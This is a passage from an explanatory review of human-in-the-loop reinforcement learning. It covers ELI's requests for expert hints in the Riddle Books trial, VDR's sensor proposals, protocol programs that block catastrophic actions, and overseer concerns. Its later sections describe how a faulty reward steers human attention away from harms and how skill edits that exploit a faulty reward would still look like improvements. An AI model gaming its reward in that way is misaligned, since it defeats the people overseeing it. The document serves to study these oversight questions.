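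Mandel calls the results "not fully conclusive" because of the noise and the small amount of data, and planned to continue the trial for at least another week. Mandel is more positive in the dissertation's abstract, describing the results as preliminary but saying they indicate that ELI performs well in this setting too.

### Little feedback for the experts

The experts could see the story, one or two typical diagrams from stuck pupils, a correct diagram and some existing hints. They learned very little about how their earlier hints had performed, and Mandel describes them as largely "blind". Several asked for more training during the experiments, but Mandel doubted that anyone knew the task well enough to train others. One possible solution was to show the experts successful hints, though it was unclear which to choose or whether examples would limit their creativity. Another was to have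 experts judge each other's work.

The lack of feedback matters for ELI because its score for a state falls with every action added there. If an expert keeps making the same mistake, the system gradually moves its requests to other states, even though a better-informed expert might have solved the problem on the next attempt.

The system also learned slowly because it treated each combination of state and hint separately. Evidence that a hint worked after a pupil's first request did not count towards the estimate of how well it worked after the second. Mandel suggests sharing data within each group as a first step. The system also tried new hints in every state where they applied, so a pupil who kept asking for help could get the same hint repeatedly. This could frustrate the pupil and make a reasonable hint look bad. Recording which hints a pupil had already seen would help, but every new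 hint would then enlarge the set of states.

The standard version of ELI has another weakness when there are many states, because all ten of its random draws for a state are occasionally low. If each draw for a barely visited state has a 60% chance of being low, all ten will be low about 0.6% of the time. Among 500 such states, about three would wrongly appear to need a new action, and the selector picks states that appear to need one.

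### Later reports of the trial

No later publication appears to give fuller results. Mandel's publication list, with entries up to 2023, includes no paper on the trial. The closest account is a brief passage by Mandel, Best and colleagues about an initial Riddle Books experiment, in which new hints appeared only in the exact states the experts had written them for. The results were poor, and they think this was probably because the system was too constrained.

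They do not mention ELI or the 2017 trial, so the connection is an inference. However, their definition of a state by level and diagram fits the trial, and their count of about 540 states is close to the trial's 546 possible groups. The passage could describe a longer run of the final version, in which case the early promise did not last, or one of the weaker earlier versions.

Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020) write in *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior* that the Center still intended to give the experts' hints to an RL system. By 2019 it had about 100 of these hints. If each were used only in the state it was written for, at least 440 of the 540 states would still have only the built-in hints. The researchers therefore turned to asking people in which other states an existing hint would be safe to try.

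## Requests for sensors, limits on actions, and human oversight

A tutoring program with excellent hints can still give the wrong one if it can't tell two kinds of pupil apart. In *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Keramati and Brunskill (2019) therefore extended the idea of asking people for new actions to asking them for new sensors. Their system might point the designer to pupils who have all solved problem 1 but respond differently to what follows, and the designer might add a webcam and software that detects frustration.

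### How the system proposes a new distinction

Keramati and Brunskill use *observation* for what the system records and *state* for the full situation, including what the system can't see, so one observation can cover several states. They want the smallest set of observations that allows a policy as good as the best possible with full information.

Their method, Value Driven Representation (VDR), starts with a few coarse observations and uses them to look for a good policy. Standard methods assume that the current observation and action are enough to predict what comes next, which fails when something unobserved, such as frustration, also affects it. VDR arranges past episodes in a tree that records what followed each sequence of observations and actions, and estimates a policy's value by sampling paths through the tree. While learning, it adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, which is another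 use of optimism under uncertainty.

VDR then tries out a hypothetical split of each observation. It uses expectation maximisation, a standard way to find hidden groups in data, to look for two groups that differ in their rewards or in what happens next. It relabels the old data as if a sensor had distinguished the groups, finds the best policy for the relabelled data and calculates

score = D(π_old, π_new) × [ V(π_new) − V(π_old) ].

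D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old policy's. V is the estimated value of each policy. VDR proposes the split with the highest score if that score reaches a threshold.

Suppose half the pupils who solve problem 1 are frustrated. A harder problem succeeds with 90% of the calm pupils and 30% of the frustrated ones, while a break followed by an easier problem succeeds with 50% of the calm pupils and 60% of the frustrated ones. A tutor that can't tell them apart does best to give everyone the harder problem, which succeeds 60% of the time. With a frustration sensor, it could choose for each group and succeed 75% of the time. But if the break worked for only 20% of frustrated pupils, the harder problem would be best for everyone, and the sensor would add nothing, however well it predicted failure. Some earlier methods split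 observations partly to improve prediction, whereas VDR looks for splits that improve decisions.

The score includes the change in policy because an apparent gain may come only from better estimates of the same policy's results. Splitting also leaves less data for each half, so in a fuller version of the score, Keramati and Brunskill divide the gain by its standard deviation across ten resamplings of the data. This also makes the threshold easier to interpret, because doubling every reward doubles the simple score without making the split more useful, but leaves the fuller score unchanged.

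VDR has an advantage over ELI, the 2017 rule for placing requests, because it can use old data to estimate the gain from adding a sensor. When a sensor is missing, pupils who look identical in that data may respond differently to the same exercise. ELI has to assume that a new hint could be as good as possible, because no data exist on a hint that nobody has written. VDR's threshold also gives the system a way to decide when to make a request, which the 2017 framework left to the person.

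### Two simulated tests

Cheese Maze is a small maze where several places look alike. The system loses 1 point for an ordinary move and 10 for hitting a wall, and gains 10 for reaching the cheese. VDR found the optimal policy in fewer episodes than MC-AIXI-CTW, an algorithm that had beaten other methods based on the history of observations. It did this by splitting an observation that covered both the centre and the left side of the maze, where the best moves differ.

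In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a goal up the side of a hill. VDR started with two observations and learned the optimal policy within 100 episodes, after three splits. Keramati and Brunskill report significant improvements over three baselines: Q-learning on a 20-by-20 grid of positions and speeds, tile coding (which uses overlapping grids), and a small neural network called a DQN. VDR ended with five observations, while Q-learning used 400 grid cells. But the car always started from the same position and speed, so VDR could ignore much of what might happen from other starts.

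In both tests, a program played the designer. It accepted any proposed split that scored at least 0.25, then assigned each true state to the half where the algorithm had placed it more than 50% of the time. The program always had a suitable sensor available, whereas a human designer would see a group of pupils with puzzling results and have to work out that frustration was the cause, then find a way to detect it. The groups might also not match anything measurable. Keramati and Brunskill left tests with people to later work.

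### Removing actions

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a way for a person to limit what a system can do, whereas new sensors and hints expand it. The person uses a *protocol program*, which sits between the learning system and its environment, to change the states and rewards that reach the system or to block its actions. The program needs no access to the system's internal workings, so it can be combined with any RL algorithm. This design also prevents the system from asking the person informative questions, which is the whole purpose of ELI.

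In one of their examples, the system moves around a grid with pits of lava and loses 200 points if it falls in. When it tries to step into a pit, the person blocks the move. The protocol leaves the system where it was and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The system learns to avoid the move without making it, and gets no signal that a person intervened. Once the person has blocked every catastrophic move, the protocol can repeat the blocks from a stored list and the person can stop watching.

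Pruning, as Abel and colleagues call the removal of actions, can also remove the best action by mistake. They give a condition that rules this out. Let Q*(s, a) be the true value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let Q_H(s, a) be the person's estimate. If the estimate is never wrong by more than β, for any state or action, the protocol can safely keep every action for which

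Q_H(s, a) ≥ max over a′ of Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

and remove the rest. With β = 1 and estimates of 8, 6 and 5, the cut-off is 6. The third action can go because it is worth at most 6, while the first is worth at least 7. The second has to stay because both it and the first could be worth 7.

The second action could also be worth 5 while the first is worth 9, so an action left after pruning can be up to 4β worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state this limit for the value of the system's whole policy, but they prove it only for a single action followed by optimal behaviour. A system that made a mistake of that size at each of ten steps could lose 40β.

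The condition is hard to meet when people keep inventing actions. A person's estimate is likely to be least reliable for an unusual new hint. If the estimate is far too low, the protocol removes the hint and the system never collects the data that would reveal the error. Adding a useless hint is easier to correct, since the system can try it and then stop using it.

Abel and colleagues tested pruning in two simple domains, with programs in place of people. In Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, they added a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected learner performed almost as well as one that the protocol had kept below the speed limit, but its total return over those actions was about five times worse. In a taxi simulation, preventing the taxi from dropping off its passenger in the wrong place made two algorithms learn faster.

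They also discuss where blocking may fail. A person may have to intervene well before an accident, since a fast car can't stop at the last second. In large environments, a classifier trained on the person's decisions would have to replace the list and recognise every catastrophic action. This is harder when the action space grows, because neither the list nor the classifier's training data includes actions written after the person stopped watching.

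### What the 2017 framework gives an overseer

In *Better Reinforcement Learning for Human in the Loop Systems*, a March 2019 talk at a Women in Data Science conference, Brunskill described work towards "transparent, accountable reinforcement learning approaches that can interact beneficially with people." Her more recent public statements are mostly about supporting people in their work. In *Learning2*, Nie and Brunskill (2024) propose using RL to "augment and amplify" teaching, since teachers are overburdened and short of resources. *Keynote* (AISTATS, 2026), the listing for her May 2026 talk at a conference on AI and statistics, places her lab in AI Safety @Stanford. The listing has a biography but no abstract, and an affiliation is weak evidence of what she now thinks about human input.

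The paper on where to add actions is about performance and does not discuss safety or oversight. Any lessons for an overseer, the person responsible for keeping the system's behaviour acceptable, are therefore inferences.

The clearest benefit is that people control what the system can do. They write each new action and decide when to add it, so the action space grows only when they add to it, and the system can't give a pupil a hint that nobody wrote.

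However, the system directs people's attention to the states where it estimates that reward could improve most. If a hint helps 95% of pupils and humiliates the other 5%, the measured reward may have little room to improve. The state where the hint is given would then rank low, and an overseer who checked only the states the system ranked highest would rarely see the problem.

The framework also has no step for vetoing or removing an action. The RL algorithm stops using actions that earn little reward, but it keeps using a harmful action that earns a lot. A protocol like the one Abel and colleagues describe could add this step, but it would need a different condition for pruning. Their condition protects the action that is best according to the reward, which may be the one the overseer wants to remove when the reward is faulty.

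Designers would also have to decide how a veto affects later requests. If a vetoed hint still counts towards a state's number of actions, the state falls in ELI's ranking as if an ordinary hint had failed. If it doesn't count, the state keeps its high rank and people may soon have to write another hint for it.

### A wrong reward misdirects the requests

Both parts of the gap that ELI measures depend on the reward function, which Mandel and colleagues assume is correct. A mistake in the reward function therefore changes where people add actions.

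Suppose a learning game rewards minutes played. In one state, pupils understand the idea quickly and leave. In another, they are stuck but keep clicking. If each state has one action and a maximum value of 10, their values in minutes might be 2 and 9, giving ELI scores of 8/3 = 2.67 and 1/3 = 0.33. Teachers would write new material for the pupils who had already learned before helping those who were stuck. The system would then judge that material by the same faulty reward and keep whatever made pupils stay longest.

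Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work by Finale Doshi-Velez and others that makes the opposite assumption, that the expert is perfect and the reward signal is inaccurate. In a school or clinic, both the expert and the reward may be wrong.

People can also use their limited time to check the reward. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) worked with a nonprofit that helps homeless people apply for housing. Its records of clients' progress are in about 40,000 case notes, too many for experts to label in full. A language model can label them cheaply, but before further training it missed much of the progress. Experts found major milestones in an estimated 4.6% of notes from 2019, and the model's figure was 3.6 percentage points lower.

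Their method chooses which outcomes experts should label to estimate a policy's value as precisely as possible. When the budget covered 30–50% of the housing placement data, it matched the precision of random selection with 26–31% fewer expert labels. The method evaluates policies and does not add actions, but it suggests a useful addition to the 2017 framework. Before asking for another hint, the system could sometimes ask an expert whether an apparently good outcome really was good.

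### Who bears the cost of a bad suggestion

In the 2017 simulations, the poor expert's bad suggestions reduced only simulated reward. In a clinic, a bad suggestion could harm a patient before the system had enough data to stop using it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) makes the more general point that experimenting with RL policies in live classrooms and clinics raises ethical concerns, which can make it infeasible to collect the exploratory data RL needs. The 2017 framework requires some of this experimentation for every new action.

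Some of Brunskill's other work addresses part of this problem. Her research statement describes a method that learns policies from historical data and guarantees that they will satisfy safety or fairness constraints in use. In a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, the method used three to five months of patient data to find personalised insulin policies that met limits on low blood sugar. But historical data contain no results for a newly written action.

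In *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024) estimate the long-term performance of a policy that includes new actions after running it for only a short period. This could reveal a disappointing treatment sooner, though some patients would still have to try it first.

One advantage of the 2017 framework is that people write the added actions, so others can inspect them. Another teacher could have read all 15 hints that experts added under ELI in the Riddle Books trial before any pupil saw them. But reading a hint does not reveal how the system will use it, such as whether it will show the hint to the same pupil repeatedly, so an overseer would also need to inspect the policy and its results. The Center for Game Science's later work on where existing hints would be safe to try comes closer to this kind of check.

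### When language models write the actions

The argument from human authorship is much weaker when software writes the actions. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents Skill-α, which trains a language model to edit a *skill*, here a text that guides another model's work. The reward for each edit depends on how the edit changes the second model's performance. On three benchmarks, including one for spreadsheet tasks, the resulting skills worked better than those from prompting-based methods, and the gains carried over to other models.

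ELI estimates a similar quantity, the gain from one more addition. Skill-α can measure the gain from an edit because a model can attempt the same task before and after it, whereas a tutor can't teach the same pupil twice from the same starting point. If the reward is faulty, however, an edit that exploits the fault would still look like an improvement.

Software can also extend what robots do. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), AI agents explore by physical interaction and turn what they learn into reusable skills. Including executable code in the skills, rather than text alone, raised the first-episode success rate of an agent using the model Sol from 15.0% to 67.5%. With code, an agent using Opus became faster, but its success rate fell from 70.0% to 67.5%. An overseer can read such code, but predicting what it will make a robot do is probably harder than judging a one-sentence hint.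 *SkillLens* (2026) presents an interactive system that people can use to diagnose and refine agents' skills.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more restrictive approach to robot learning. The robot arm starts each task with 20 successful human demonstrations, and a person can take control during training to correct it. The system learns from these human actions to score how closely a possible movement resembles what people do in that situation. A "Human Action Fence" contains the movements that score at least 90% as high as a reference action learned from successful human experience.

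Within the limits, the system can favor a movement that differs from the human's if it predicts that the movement will work better. Outside them, it values a movement below the reference action, with a penalty that grows with distance, so the robot learns to move back within the limits. On five tasks, including assembling gears and unscrewing a bottle cap, the robot reached 90% success without human help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and its final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%.

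Luo and colleagues designed the fence to speed up learning. It changes what the system learns but does not physically block a movement, as Abel and colleagues' protocol would. It may also keep the robot from discovering a good technique that is far from anything people have shown it. A person can widen the fence by demonstrating the technique, but has to notice that this is needed, because the system has no equivalent of ELI to request a demonstration where one would help most.
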